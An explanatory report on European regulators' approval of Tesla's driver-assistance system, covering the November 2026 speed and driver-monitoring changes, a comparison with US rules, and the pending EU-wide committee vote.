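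Traficom's overall view was nevertheless positive. It did not dispute the safety benefits Tesla advertises. It said the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver and copes well in difficult weather and without lane markings. This is compatible with its worries about takeovers, because a car can drive better than most people on nearly every trip and still be hard for the driver to take over when it makes a mistake.

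Finland recognised the Dutch approval in the second week of November, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology site. The Finnish regulator said that before any EU-wide approval, it expected Tesla to make further improvements to keep drivers attentive. RDW approved a set of such changes within days.

### Tesla Assisted Driving and the November changes

RDW approved two rounds of changes that month. On 3 November it accepted the name Tesla Assisted Driving for the car's display and manual. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that Tesla had been using the name on its European websites since 8 October. Germany's transport ministry had called the name "Full Self-Driving" somewhat misleading.

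The same update cut the maximum speed margin, which is how far above the speed limit a driver can let the car go, from 50% to 10%. The setting now returns to zero each time the car starts. UA.News' *Tesla limits driver-assistance speeding in Europe* gives the old maximum as 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone and 150 km/h on a 100 km/h road. The new maximums are 33 and 110 km/h.

Tesla had defended a wide margin by arguing that the car sometimes misreads the speed limit and that driving slower than everyone else can disrupt traffic. But higher speeds give the driver less time to react. A driver who needs three seconds to respond to an error covers 125 metres at 150 km/h and 92 metres at 110. ETSC had argued that R171 forbids such a margin, so the 10% limit is a compromise.

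RDW approved the second round on 16 November, according to Playtech's *Tesla îți cere mâinile pe volan peste 130 km/h în Europa*. These changes deal more directly with supervision:

- The car warns inattentive drivers earlier.
- If the driver is inattentive while the car carries out a manoeuvre, it immediately records a full strike.
- Above 130 km/h, drivers must keep their hands on the wheel.
- To raise the maximum speed above what the car has set, the driver must confirm by scrolling a wheel on the steering wheel. The speed-limit sign on the display flashes red when the car exceeds the limit.

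RDW tested the update on its track and on public roads and found no unintended effects. It also approved extra safeguards against misuse but didn't disclose what they were, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. Tesla decides when cars get the update.

Earlier warnings should help most when a driver is looking at a phone or the centre screen, because a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres every second. They may also cause more false alarms, particularly in cities. The rule on manoeuvres carries a similar risk, because one camera error can now count as a full strike. A driver who turns to check the blind spot during a lane change could, in principle, get a strike for supervising properly. To avoid this, the system would have to distinguish that glance from one at a passenger.

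Even so, penalising a driver for looking away makes more sense during a manoeuvre than on an empty stretch of motorway, because lane changes and turns leave less room for a late correction. The rule still won't detect a driver who watches the whole manoeuvre but assumes the car will handle it.

The hands-on rule applies only on fast motorways. With a 10% margin, the car can exceed 130 km/h only where the limit is about 120 or higher, or where there is no limit, as on parts of the German autobahn. The rule makes sense because at that speed the car travels about 22 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds it takes to reach the wheel. But Traficom was worried about bends and ice on roads with limits of 60 to 100 km/h, and the new rule doesn't change hands-free driving there. If the car checks for hands by measuring torque, a weight on the wheel can still satisfy the rule.

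### European and US rules side by side

The European column below covers the system as RDW had approved it by mid-November 2026, though not every car had the new software by then.

| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Tesla Assisted Driving | FSD (Supervised) |
| Who approves the software | RDW, before release | Tesla itself; NHTSA can act afterwards |
| Hands | May leave the wheel up to 130 km/h | May leave the wheel at any speed |
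| Reminders | Earlier since November | Less frequent since 2025 |
| Inattention during a manoeuvre | A full strike at once | A strikeout only after ignored warnings |
| Phone in hand | A quick warning, according to RDW | Forbidden in the manual, but one tester used a phone for 80 seconds without an alert |
| Speeding | At most 10% over the limit; setting returns to 0% at each start | Depends on the speed profile the driver chooses |
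| Suspension | Up to a week in some cases | A week after five strikeouts |
| Regular reports | Monthly to RDW, for now | Federal crash reports |

Individual countries can be stricter still. Italy recognised the Dutch approval in November but requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, according to SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026).

In principle, Tesla could learn a lot by comparing the two markets, since many of the cars are the same models with the same cabin cameras. If European drivers look away less and intervene sooner, that would support the stricter rules. But the driving software and the roads also differ, so comparing crash rates alone couldn't show whether the rules work. Tesla would need to compare European drivers just before and just after the November update, and the monthly reports to RDW might contain enough data for that.

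### The vote in Brussels

The Dutch approval is provisional. EU-wide approval requires a vote in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, in which all 27 member states take part. At least 15 of them, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour.

The committee discussed the system in June and October without voting. It postponed its next meeting from 1 December to 15 December, according to ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026). The agenda sets aside 30 minutes for Tesla and for the first time includes the phrase "with possible vote", Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) reports. Because the vote is only a possibility, the committee could postpone the decision again.

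By late November, twelve countries, including the Netherlands, had authorised the system, but they make up only 28.6% of the population. Tesla Mag calculated what the two largest countries would add:

| Countries voting in favour | Number | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|
| The twelve that already allow the system | 12 | 28.6% |
| With Germany | 13 | 47.1% |
| With Germany and France | 14 | 62.4% |
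| Needed | 15 | 65% |

Germany announced its support in October, after Tesla agreed to the 10% speed margin. France had been one of the strongest critics of the speeding and the driver monitoring. On 4 December its transport minister announced that France would vote in favour, as Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reported. The French ministry also asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system's performance in France.

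Even if all twelve countries vote yes, Tesla is still one country and 2.6 percentage points short. They don't have to, and Traficom has said publicly that recognising the Dutch approval doesn't commit Finland to voting for it. *Tesla's Christmas wish* (TechCentral.ie) reports that Sweden's transport administration had opposed approval unless Tesla removed the ability to exceed speed limits. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports a letter in which the European Commission said that everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary before an EU-wide release. The Netherlands had submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November.

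ETSC urged governments to vote no, arguing that a closed committee shouldn't decide such an important matter and that the UN process for revising R171 is more open. It also acknowledged that it knew of no Article 39 proposal the committee had rejected, and that the Commission usually schedules a vote only when it expects a majority.

If the committee rejects the proposal, RDW must withdraw its approval within six months, and the national approvals based on it will lapse. If the committee accepts it, the Commission will have to adapt the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which other manufacturers could use the same exemptions. The committee is therefore also deciding how closely other companies' hands-free cars will have to monitor their drivers on ordinary European roads.
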